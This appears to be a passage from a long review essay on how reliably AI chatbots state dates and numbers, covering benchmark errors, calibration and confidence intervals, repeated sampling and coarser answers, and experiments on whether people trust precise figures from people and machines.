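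*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested calculation more directly, with 500 everyday problems that mostly supply the numbers. Answers had to match an online calculator's result to the last displayed digit. In October 2025, five chatbots scored between 45% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 63% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Rounding or precision problems made up 34.7% of the errors, and calculation mistakes made up 33.4%. Most of the rest came from a wrong formula or assumption.

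One question asks for the balance after 18 months on a deposit of $50,000 at 5% a year, compounded weekly. Eighteen months is 78 weeks, so the answer is

50,000 × (1 + 0.05/52)⁷⁸ = $53,892.27

ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65, which is $16.38 too high. The answer is given to the cent, but even the tens digit is wrong. Lee and colleagues' 2% tolerance would accept it, since the error is 0.03%. ORCA's scores are therefore little help in judging how often chatbots make large errors. Some errors were large, though, such as Claude's answer of 294 milliwatts instead of 42 for the power lost in a resistor. Most of ORCA's authors work for Omni Calculator, whose calculators supplied the reference answers. The models tested are now more than a year old.

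A model that can run code can use a program for arithmetic, which should prevent most errors like the $16 one, but the program can't correct a wrong input. Tambi and colleagues' agents could use Python, and misread digits were still the most common cause of failure in October 2026.

Better arithmetic does not stop a model from inventing figures either. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), extra training on numerical skills improved a model's arithmetic but made it invent more numbers. Training on a similar amount of ordinary financial text instead cut one measure of invented figures from 82.5% to 64.6%. The researchers suggest that the numerical training made the model more fluent with figures without teaching it when to leave them out.

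### Repeating a wrong source

A figure copied perfectly from a document is still wrong if the document is wrong. In 7 of Tambi and colleagues' 70 questions, the printed figure disagrees with the totals in its own table. The answer key uses the totals, so an agent that copied the printed figure would get those questions wrong.

Databases have similar faults. Human reviewers checked 354 of Lee and colleagues' questions and found 86 faulty ones, 30 of which relied on outdated or incorrect database entries. Most of those 30 were about company finances, whose figures change every quarter. The web is even less controlled. The Decoder reports that Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth among the 5,380 sources that Google's AI Overviews cited in Oumi's test.

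A bad source can make a model less accurate than no source at all. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) tested a system that writes reports on chest X-rays. On a scale from 0 to 1, its clinical accuracy score was 0.20 without retrieved evidence, 0.40 with relevant evidence and 0.04 with mismatched evidence. The system copied from mismatched evidence even more often than from relevant evidence, because it had no mechanism for deciding when to copy. The study concerned medical findings, not numbers, but the same cause would apply to both.

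## Can the model tell which of its figures are wrong?

Models give some indication of which of their figures are wrong, but no signal that researchers have tested identifies the wrong ones reliably. When Claude Fable 5.2 answers a question on AA-Omniscience, it is wrong about 13% of the time, and a user would want to know whether a given figure is one of the errors. Models with very low hallucination rates decline most of the questions they can't answer correctly, so some usable signal probably exists.

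Researchers have mostly studied three possible signs of whether a model's answer is right: the confidence it states when asked, the probability it assigns to its own tokens, and how often it repeats the answer when asked again.

To be useful, a signal has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and good calibration does not guarantee this. A model that stated 87% confidence in every answer and was right 87% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone find the other 13%. A common measure of how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect one 100%.

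### Stated confidence

In 2024, Wei and colleagues asked several OpenAI models to give their best guess at each SimpleQA question and state their confidence as a percentage. Answers with higher percentages were right more often, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. The larger models overstated it less than the smaller ones.

Newer results vary widely between models. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each. Some were calculations or spatial puzzles. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They scored the models with the Brier score, which is the average of

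(p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random with a 25% chance of being right, and states 25% every time, scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of the newest. But accuracy also improves the Brier score, so a model that gets every calculation right will score well on those questions even if its confidence hardly varies.

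*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which models answered questions from documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Its stated confidence implied about 2 wrong answers in 100, and it gave about 18. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated confidence that closely matched its accuracy on clean material, but it was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

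Stated confidence can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their right answers and in their wrong ones. The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared as the user's but as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's.

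*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six leading models could judge an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, stated confidence either carried no information about which answers were right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a stated 90% mostly indicated which model had produced it. Guessing an author's age is a narrow and unusual task, though, and confidence may be a better guide to accuracy for dates and numbers.

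Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, offer some support for that. They had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate their own confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. The best single rating, most often effort, predicted errors better than confidence did, by about 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC on average. But effort was most useful on reasoning tasks. Confidence and ability predicted errors best on recall tasks, so asking a model about effort would probably do little to help a user check a date it recalled.

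Training may partly cause the overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites a finding by Xie and colleagues (2026) that models trained to imitate examples tend to have calibrated confidence, while training that optimises a reward makes them overconfident. This is consistent with most benchmarks giving no credit for expressing doubt.

### Ranges that are too narrow

When the answer is a number, a range can be more informative than a percentage confidence. If a model gives a hundred 90% intervals, about ninety should contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is called the coverage.

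In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) measured coverage with FermiEval, a set of 1,000 rough-estimate questions from the Science Olympiad, a competition for school students. They split the questions evenly into a training set and a test set. Every answer is a power of ten. For example, it would take about 10¹³ pennies to cover Pennsylvania. The models had to give a lower and an upper power of ten, so "10¹² to 10¹⁴" would be a correct range for the pennies question.

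Epstein and colleagues mainly tested small, cheap models of the time, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. Because the answers are powers of ten, each miss was off by a factor of at least ten. The intervals contained the true answer about as often whether the researchers asked for 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% intervals.

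Epstein and colleagues suggest, as an assumption, that a model uses only some of the possible values each time it answers and treats them as the full range. If those values hold a share β of the total probability, an interval with a nominal level of p should contain the truth β × p of the time. With β at 0.65, that predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%. The match is fairly close, but predicting 62% at all three levels would fit slightly better.

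Larger and newer models have the same problem. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. One was the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data and avoided statistics that appear word for word in print, so the models had to estimate.

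The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve it. These results are not comparable with FermiEval's 65%, because estimating a percentage requires much more precision than estimating a power of ten.

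*OpenEstimate* (2025) had six leading models give their estimates as probability distributions. These were about as informative as five random observations from the real data.

Models can give ranges that are too narrow even when they have the data to work them out. *CausalDS* (2026) tested models on data analysis, and GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals for the size of a causal effect contained the true value only 46% of the time. This figure is rough because each run had at most a few dozen tasks, but even a generous margin of error would leave it far below 95%.

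### Token probabilities

Epstein and colleagues also used a model's token probabilities to build better intervals. They had GPT-4o-mini answer with only the power of ten, given as a whole number, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They then added these probabilities, starting with the highest, until the total passed the target.

Suppose the model gives 10⁴ a probability of 0.50, 10⁵ a probability of 0.28, 10³ a probability of 0.14 and 10⁶ a probability of 0.06. The first two add up to 0.78, and including 10³ brings the total to 0.92. The 90% interval therefore runs from 10³ to 10⁵.

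| Nominal level | Coverage of the ranges the model wrote | Coverage of ranges built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The model and the questions were the same in both columns, so the token probabilities held information about uncertainty that was missing from the written ranges. The ranges based on those probabilities still fell short of every coverage target. Epstein and colleagues also used the Winkler score, which adds the width of each range to a penalty for missing the answer. This score improved at the 95% and 99% levels but got worse at 90%, from 27.9 to 33.3, because the ranges had widened more than the extra coverage justified.

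Most users can't apply this method. Of the commercial models in the study, only GPT-4o-mini was available through a service that revealed enough token probabilities. The method also works best when the whole answer fits in one token. A longer answer can be worded in several ways, such as "August 4, 1961" and "4 August 1961", and each wording gets only part of the answer's total probability.

One way around the wording problem is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and measure the probability it assigns to the token "True". *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversations with models, found that this probability was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But it barely changed when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer, and changed mainly when the user contradicted the model with a wrong alternative.

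A high token probability can even be a sign that an answer is wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when reasoning was on. After a page of reasoning that arrives at 42, almost any model will write 42 with high probability, whether or not the reasoning was sound, so the probability may be a poor guide to correctness. That would explain why a high probability might tell us little, but not why it was a sign of error.

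### Correcting ranges with known answers

If a model's ranges are always too narrow, a user can measure by how much and widen them. Conformal adjustment does this with a calibration set, a set of questions whose answers are already known.

Suppose a historian asks a model for 80% ranges for the founding years of nine towns whose real founding years she has on record. For each town, she notes how many years the true date falls outside the range. If it falls inside, she notes its distance from the nearer end as a negative number. In order, her nine scores are

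−6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 2, 5, 11, 30

Only five of the nine ranges contain the true year. To correct the ranges, she takes the k-th score in the list, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

α is the share of misses she will accept, and n is the number of known answers. With α at 0.2 and n at 9, k is 8. The eighth score is 11, so she widens every new range by 11 years at each end. If the model dates the founding of the invented town of Harnby to between 1840 and 1850, her corrected range is 1829 to 1861.

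For a 95% range, k would be 10, but she has only nine scores. The formula needs at least 19 known answers for a 95% range and at least 99 for a 99% range.

The correction brought the FermiEval models close to their targets, and it did the same for most of Hobor and colleagues' models and topics. But the corrected ranges can be too wide to be of much use. Under Hobor and colleagues' formula, the new range extends 2 to 5 times the old width on each side of the estimate, so it is 4 to 10 times as wide as the original. They describe it as 2 to 5 times as wide. A range of 30% to 40% around an estimate of 35% would become 15% to 55% at the narrowest.

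The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the calibration set. If the historian's nine towns were all famous cities and Harnby is an obscure village, an extra 11 years may be far too little. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so a set of 95% ranges could cover nearly every well-known town but miss a large share of the villages.

### Asking again

Repeating a question is a way to gauge a model's confidence without token probabilities or a set of known answers. Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI's models each SimpleQA question 100 times. In every model, the more often the most frequent answer appeared, the more likely it was to be right. For o1-preview, the best calibrated, frequency roughly matched accuracy, so an answer that appeared 80 times out of 100 was right about 80% of the time. The same model overstated its confidence when asked to give it as a percentage.

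Harnby's population shows why asking a question repeatedly can help identify unreliable digits. The hypothetical model gave an 88% probability to figures starting with "48" but spread its probability almost evenly across the possible last three digits. If the system picks each token at random according to its probability, two answers will both start with "48" about 77% of the time. When they do, their last three digits will all match only about once in a thousand tries. A user who asked three times might get 48,317, 48,902 and 48,046. The model has some basis for the repeated "48", but the changing digits are almost certainly ungrounded.

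Asking the same question again reveals nothing if the system always picks the most likely token. Each attempt also needs a new conversation, because the model can copy an earlier answer that is still in the context.

### Coarser answers

When a model gives a user several answers to the same question, the part they share can serve as a safer answer. Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. He was born on December 1, 1958, so only the year was right in all three.

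If a date is correct to the day, its year and decade are also correct, so making an answer coarser never lowers its chance of being right. However, the best coarser answer is not always a calendar unit. If a model's answers are split evenly between 1959 and 1960, "1959 or 1960" covers them all, while "the 1950s" is less precise and covers only half.

Yona and colleagues turned this into a method. They took several answers to the same question from a model and had a language model state what they had in common, or reply "I don't know" if they shared nothing meaningful. They tested the method on two versions of Google's PaLM 2 with 12,452 questions, each with correct answers at several levels of detail.

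When the models answered in the ordinary way, accepting coarser answers as correct raised accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, because they seldom gave coarser answers. With the new method, the gain was nearly 20 points. The smaller PaLM 2 model originally got about half the questions wrong. Letting it say "I don't know" cut this to a little over a third, but it then declined to answer about 20% of the questions. With the new method, it made about as few errors and declined only 7%, because 20% of its answers were coarse but correct.

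As subjects became more obscure, the accuracy of detailed answers fell steeply, but the accuracy of coarser answers levelled off. The models evidently had rough information about many people and places whose details they got wrong. Yona and colleagues point out that some of the correct coarser answers may be guesses, since a model could guess that a person with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia. Their questions asked for people, places and organisations, so it is unknown how much coarser answers would improve accuracy for dates and numbers.

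In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) added a calibration step. They took 100 answers to each SimpleQA question from Llama 3 8B, then had GPT-4o write a series of claims, each vaguer than the last and covering more of the 100 answers. They used half of the questions to work out how many answers a claim had to cover to reach target accuracies from 55% to 95%. On the other half, claims that covered the required number slightly exceeded each target.

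They also trained a model to rewrite claims in this way. It left the date of the United States' founding, July 4, 1776, unchanged at every confidence level they list. For the birthday of a man named Miguel Díaz, it started with "May 8, 1994," gave only the year at a moderate confidence level, and at a high level wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate."

That sentence may well be true, but it is useless. Jiang and colleagues' grader accepted any answer consistent with the truth, however vague, and its instructions even count "living thing" as correct when the answer is "lion". Their accuracy figures therefore show that vaguer answers can be more reliable, but not how much useful detail is left at 95%. Yona and colleagues' informativeness score would penalise such an answer.

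### Errors that repetition misses

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes that techniques for detecting hallucinations detect consistency, not correctness.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors persist when the question changes form. They put questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an older quiz-style test, to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, they reworded the question, changed the instructions and varied how randomly the system picked tokens. They classed an error as unstable (the paper's term is "semantic illusion") if any version produced the right answer, and as recurring (a "confabulation") if every version produced a wrong answer with no sign of doubt.

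| Type of error | Models told only to answer | "I don't know" also invited |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable: some version gets the right answer | 62% | 64% |
| Recurring: every version gets a wrong answer | 36% | 4% |
| Never right, but doubt expressed at least once | 2% | 32% |

Inviting the models to say "I don't know" turned most recurring errors into admissions of doubt. However, an error counted as an admission if the model expressed doubt in just one of the versions, so somebody who asks only once might still get a confident wrong answer. The few recurring errors that remained were the hardest to catch. Seven detection methods that rely on uncertainty missed half of them, compared with 36% of the unstable errors.

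A user may not notice that an error is unstable. For the typical unstable error, Llama answered correctly on only 13% of the rewordings and Gemma on 17%, or about four or five out of thirty. If a user asked ten times and took the most common answer, it could easily be wrong. Kim and colleagues counted an error as recurring if every answer was wrong, even if the wrong answers differed. If a model gave a different false birthday each time, the error would count as recurring, but a user who asked twice would see the answers conflict.

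Some errors may also seem unstable only because the model sometimes guesses the right answer by luck. If a model has learned only the decade of an event and guesses the year at random, ten independent guesses will include the right year about 65% of the time. Kim and colleagues would then treat the year as something the model could recall, although it had never learned it. Their test is more convincing for full dates and long numbers, which are very hard to guess.

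Repeating a question is least reliable as a check when the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Althoubi describes a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen answers to each question and looked at errors where all fifteen agreed. A detector based on how much the answers varied had an AUROC of 46% on these errors, slightly worse than chance, compared with 88% on errors where the answers differed.

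Written reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. Althoubi asked the Qwen3 models each question eight times, with reasoning on and off, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to a question would be identical. On a set of mathematics problems, turning reasoning on raised this chance from 30% to 49% in the larger model. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the overall harm was small. The tests were all mathematics or multiple choice, so the effect on remembered dates and numbers could be different.

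A model can give the same wrong figure every time it is asked. A misprint may appear on many web pages, or the model may give a person's date of death as their date of birth. In the Treasury scans, a faint 8 led different agents to the same wrong balance. Disagreement between repeated answers is therefore much stronger evidence that a figure is wrong than agreement is that it is right. If the last digits of the Edinburgh Castle count changed each time, a user could reject them without looking anything up, but if the model gave 2,111,532 every time, the user would need a source such as ALVA's table to find the error.

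## Do people trust a figure more because it is precise?

In several experiments, people trusted exact figures more than rounded ones when they believed a person had supplied them. Fewer studies have tested figures from machines, and their results conflict. This matters because a user who takes 2,111,532 as a sign that the model looked the number up has little reason to check it against ALVA's table.

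### Exact answers from strangers

The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer ran two experiments on this question with Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and Ashley Angulo. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes the first, in which volunteers read answers to geography questions that other people had supposedly given. Some answers had more digits than others, such as 20.85 miles instead of 21. The volunteers judged the people who gave more digits to be more confident. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* gives another pair of answers, 2,611 miles and 2,600 miles. Both have four digits, so the only clue to confidence is that 2,600 looks rounded.

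In the second experiment, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of goods in a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. Audience members suggested prices, some round, such as $60, and some precise, such as $63. The participants then chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, and preferred those who had suggested precise prices. The Association for Psychological Science calls the preference clear but does not give its size. It also warns that charlatans could use false precision to pass as experts.

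People will even accept some error in exchange for precision. *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012) describes an experiment by Yaniv and Foster in which the true value was $22.5 billion. 80% of participants preferred the estimate "$18–20 billion" to "$20–40 billion", although only the second contains the true value. This preference is reasonable for someone who has to act on a single number, because the midpoint of the narrow range is $3.5 billion from the true value and the midpoint of the wide range is $7.5 billion from it. But it also means that advisers can gain approval by claiming more precision than they have.

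### Why "120 minutes" sounds more exact than "2 hours"

Zhang and Schwarz tested whether people draw conclusions from the unit alone. They told 90 students how long a construction project would take and asked them to circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. They also asked 267 people on a university campus to imagine their car needed complicated repairs and to give the shortest and longest time they might have to wait.

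| Task | Stated time | Average gap between earliest and latest |
|---|---|---|
| Construction project | 1 year | 140 days |
| Construction project | 12 months | 105 days |
| Construction project | 52 weeks | 84 days |
| Car repair | 1 month | 24.8 days |
| Car repair | 30 days | 20.6 days |
| Car repair | 31 days | 20.3 days |

A year and 52 weeks differ by only a day or two, but the students allowed far less room for error when the estimate was in weeks. In another test, Zhang and Schwarz found that people expected a battery to run for 89 minutes if its maker promised "up to 2 hours", and 106 minutes if it promised "up to 120 minutes".

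The battery result may have a simpler explanation, which is that 120 is a bigger number than 2. Other researchers have found that people see a bigger difference between warranties of 84 and 108 months than between warranties of 7 and 9 years. The car repair result counts against this explanation. If people had merely reacted to the bigger number, "30 days" should have made them expect a longer delay than "1 month" did. Instead, it narrowed the range of dates they expected at both ends.

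Zhang and Schwarz explain their results using the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that people treat conversation as a joint effort and expect each other to follow four maxims. Speakers should say only what they know to be true (quality), give as much information as the listener needs but no more (quantity), stay relevant (relation) and be easy to understand (manner). People often break these maxims, but listeners still interpret speakers as if they were trying to follow them.

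"120 minutes" is clumsier than "2 hours", so the obvious reason for a cooperative speaker to use it is that she knows the time to within a few minutes. In Zhang and Schwarz's example, a friend is driving over from another city. If she says she will arrive in 2 hours, she can take two and a half without having misled anybody, but if she says 115 minutes and is half an hour late, her host may start to worry.

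On this account, extra precision should have no effect when the listener doubts that the speaker is following the rules. Zhang and Schwarz tested this in two further studies, one with a speaker who seemed to lack the relevant knowledge and one with a speaker who seemed untrustworthy. The effect disappeared in both.

Precision should also matter only when it is relevant to the question. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, told people that the basketball player LeBron James, who ranked fifth in the league for shooting accuracy, had made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. Those who read "50.2%" guessed that the eighth-ranked player had made 47.3%, and those who read "50%" guessed 41.0%. The extra digit made no reliable difference to guesses about the player ranked 108th. Readers apparently took the decimal as a sign that small differences mattered, and ignored it when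 small differences could not matter. By the same logic, the last digits of a visitor count should impress a journalist who needs the official number more than a tourist who wonders whether the castle will be crowded.

### Do more exact answers deserve more trust?

A precise answer from a person is a weak but real sign of knowledge. In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (Welsh, Navarro and Begg, 2011), 40 people read 40 facts with four-digit answers, none of which ended in zero, and then answered questions about 20 of them. Of their 800 answers, 410 ended in at least one zero, far more than chance would produce. Most participants were evidently rounding when they could not remember the last digits.

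Welsh and colleagues then compared precision with accuracy within each person's answers. The average rank correlation was 0.22, and it was positive for 29 of the 40 people. This is weak, but the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was hardly stronger, at 0.27. Precision also carried some information that the confidence ratings did not. In a smaller pilot study with harder questions, the correlation between precision and accuracy was 0.51.

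Seven participants never rounded, and their answers were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else. They were also slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues suspect that these people typed meaningless last digits when they did not know the real ones. In the pilot studies, some participants seemed to do this by running a finger along the keyboard, which gives answers such as 123. Seven people are too few to prove much, but a language model that gives every number to the last digit is doing what they did.

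A short calculation shows why this habit makes precision useless as a sign. Suppose a visitor to Harnby, the invented town, asks a passer-by for its population and gets an exact figure. Let k be the share of passers-by who know the population, all of whom state it exactly, and let g be the chance that somebody who does not know gives an exact figure anyway. Then the chance that this passer-by knows is

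k / (k + (1 − k) × g)

If 30% of passers-by know the population and a fifth of the others would invent an exact figure, the chance that a passer-by who gives an exact figure knows the population is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%. That is more than double the 30% chance before the passer-by spoke. If everyone who doesn't know would invent an exact figure, the chance stays at 30%.

Nobody seems to have measured g for language models by comparing the accuracy of their exact answers with that of their rounded ones. The closest evidence suggests that g was high in older models. When Yona and colleagues accepted coarser answers as correct, PaLM 2's accuracy barely rose, because the model seldom gave such answers.

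Some current models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon with its very low hallucination rate, usually decline to answer when they lack a fact, which lowers g. A figure from such a model is more believable because the model answered at all. If the model writes out every digit whenever it answers, the number of digits doesn't make the figure any more believable.

### Figures from a machine

People might already discount precision when it comes from a machine. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) tested this by asking 112 people online what a shop had paid for a DVD drive it was selling for either $30 or $29.75. Half read that this was the price at a major retailer. The other half chose three retailers and watched a computer program appear to fetch and average their prices.

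| Source of the price | Price shown | Estimated cost to the shop, in dollars below the price |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $30 | 8.2 |
| Retailer | $29.75 | 4.7 |
| Computer program | $30 | 7.6 |
| Computer program | $29.75 | 8.1 |

When the price came from a retailer, people kept their estimates much closer to the exact price than to the round one. When it came from the program, exactness made no difference. Zhang and Schwarz conclude that people read meaning into a number a person chose but not into one a program calculated.

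The experiment does not quite isolate that difference. The retailer's figure was a single price, while the program's was an average of three, and people expect averages to be odd amounts whoever calculates them. The groups were also small, at about 28 people each, and the statistical evidence for a difference between retailer and program was modest (p just under 0.04). A program that averages prices is also very different from a chatbot, which writes in full sentences and answers follow-up questions. If users treat a chatbot as a partner in conversation, Grice's maxims should apply to it, and users should again find precise figures more convincing.

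In the five studies reported in *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021), consumers rated information from an AI system more highly, and were more willing to act on it, when it was precise. Kim, Giroux and Lee expected precision to have these effects by raising trust, and they report evidence that it did. This is the most direct evidence that precision raises trust in AI, but the paper appeared in May 2021, before ChatGPT, and concerned marketing. No published experiment seems to vary the number of digits in a chatbot's factual answers and measure how far people believe them.

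A much larger study of an automated tool found a tiny effect in the opposite direction. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) had 3,422 American adults use a mock calculator that put their lifetime risk of kidney cancer at close to 2%, shown with up to three decimal places (such as 2%, 2.1%, 2.13% or 2.133%). People found the whole number the most believable, and between 7% and 10% more of them rated it highly believable than gave that rating to the decimals. But the number of decimals explained only about 0.3% of the variation in believability, and most people who compared two of the estimates found them equally believable.

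Witteman and colleagues also give a real example of why such decimals deserve suspicion. They entered a 55-year-old woman's details into two online calculators of ten-year breast cancer risk. One gave 2.1% and the other 5.05399%, a difference of almost 3 percentage points.

Decimals may have failed to impress people here because most people realise that nobody can know their risk of cancer to three decimal places. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a principle from the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten that the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of the outcome. By this principle, a speaker loses credibility by giving an exact prediction of something that nobody can calculate. But somebody did record a date of birth or a visitor count, so readers have no such reason to doubt an exact figure for one, even if it is invented.

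### When round numbers and ranges do better

*Revisiting attribute framing* (Jain, Gaeth and colleagues, 2020) found that non-round numbers in a message made people less positive about the thing it described, especially when the message was negative. The researchers suggest that people notice an unusual number and compare it with an ideal value. A university press release, *Consumers prefer round numbers even when the specific number is better news* (2020), gives the example of a vaccine, which people would probably think less of if officials called it 91.27% effective than if they called it 90% effective, even though 91.27% is better. The research did not measure trust, and someone could react this way while fully believing the 91.27%, so the finding does not contradict Oppenheimer's.

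Precise numbers are also harder to take in, even when they are correct. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) found that people who read news stories with rounded numbers later came closer to recalling the exact values than people who had read the exact values themselves. In a study by Witteman and colleagues, people who had seen a risk with decimals had 30 to 39% lower odds of recalling it to within half of its value.

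Advisers don't seem to lose trust by giving a range instead of an exact figure, which suggests that people don't dislike uncertainty in itself. In Gaertig and Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 4,806 participants across 11 studies had to forecast uncertain events. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) followed this with 12 studies of 17,615 people, who could choose between an adviser's numerical forecast and their own. In all but one of the studies, people chose the adviser's forecast at least somewhat more often when it came with a confidence interval.

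So people seem to accept an approximate answer from an adviser, but object when the adviser sounds ignorant. For Harnby, a speaker who says "between 48,000 and 49,000" should lose much less credibility than one who says "I'm not sure". However, the advisers in these experiments were making forecasts, and people may be less tolerant of a range when they ask for a fact that somebody could look up.

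*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested ranges in a tool that 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash used for real work. The tool recommended when to work and estimated how much they would earn. Each driver saw one of four designs and rated the tool from 1 to 5 before starting to use it.

| Design | Average trust before use |
|---|---|
| Weekly total | 3.34 |
| Daily totals | 3.63 |
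| Weekly total with a low and a high estimate | 4.18 |
| The same ranges with more cautious wording | 3.37 |

The ranges raised trust at first, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to lower it. The cautious wording cancelled that gain. Daily totals, which gave finer detail, did not reliably change trust, but they made drivers more willing to keep relying on the tool. At the end of the study, trust did not differ reliably between the designs.

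These results are fragile because each design had only about 13 drivers. The two significant differences in the table have p-values of 0.028 and 0.037, but a strict test would require a value below about 0.008 because there are six pairs of designs to compare. The daily totals also tested only one kind of precision, since they split the same earnings into smaller periods without adding digits.

### When nobody checks the answer

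The drivers could compare each day's estimate with what they had earned. On days when they felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted, they rated their trust in it at about 3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.2 on other days. A person who asks a chatbot for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle has no such outcome to compare the answer with.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which people could find out how accurate their advisers had been. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but confident advisers who were wrong were rated low for credibility. When feedback was unavailable or costly to get, people trusted whoever sounded confident. They were also less likely to check confident advice for accuracy. If readers take exact digits as a sign of confidence, as Oppenheimer's volunteers did, an exact figure may discourage the check that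 would show it is wrong. None of these experiments tested the whole sequence, from exact digits to less checking, with AI.

A link to a source makes checking easier, but few people follow it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions each and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

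Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. Even this overstates how often they checked, because the researchers counted a check whenever somebody moved the mouse over a citation to see the web address. When people did this with random citations, they trusted the answer (7.55) no more than one without citations (7.73), so a brief look was probably enough to remove the trust that a bad citation added.

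*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read AI-written answers to questions on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links made them trust the answers more and be more willing to share them, and the effect was the same whether the links were valid or included broken and invented ones. This result is bleaker than Ding and colleagues', perhaps because an invented link can look relevant while a random one often looks out of place. Neither experiment focused on numbers, but a precise false figure with a plausible link beside it would gain credibility from both the precision and the link. The Decoder's report on Google's AI Overviews suggests that links often fail to support even correct answers.

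### Explanations and warnings

A model can also explain how it arrived at a figure. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people spot wrong answers. They showed high-school graduates an AI model's answers to science and mathematics exam problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The share of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from the paper's figures for overall accuracy.

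| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

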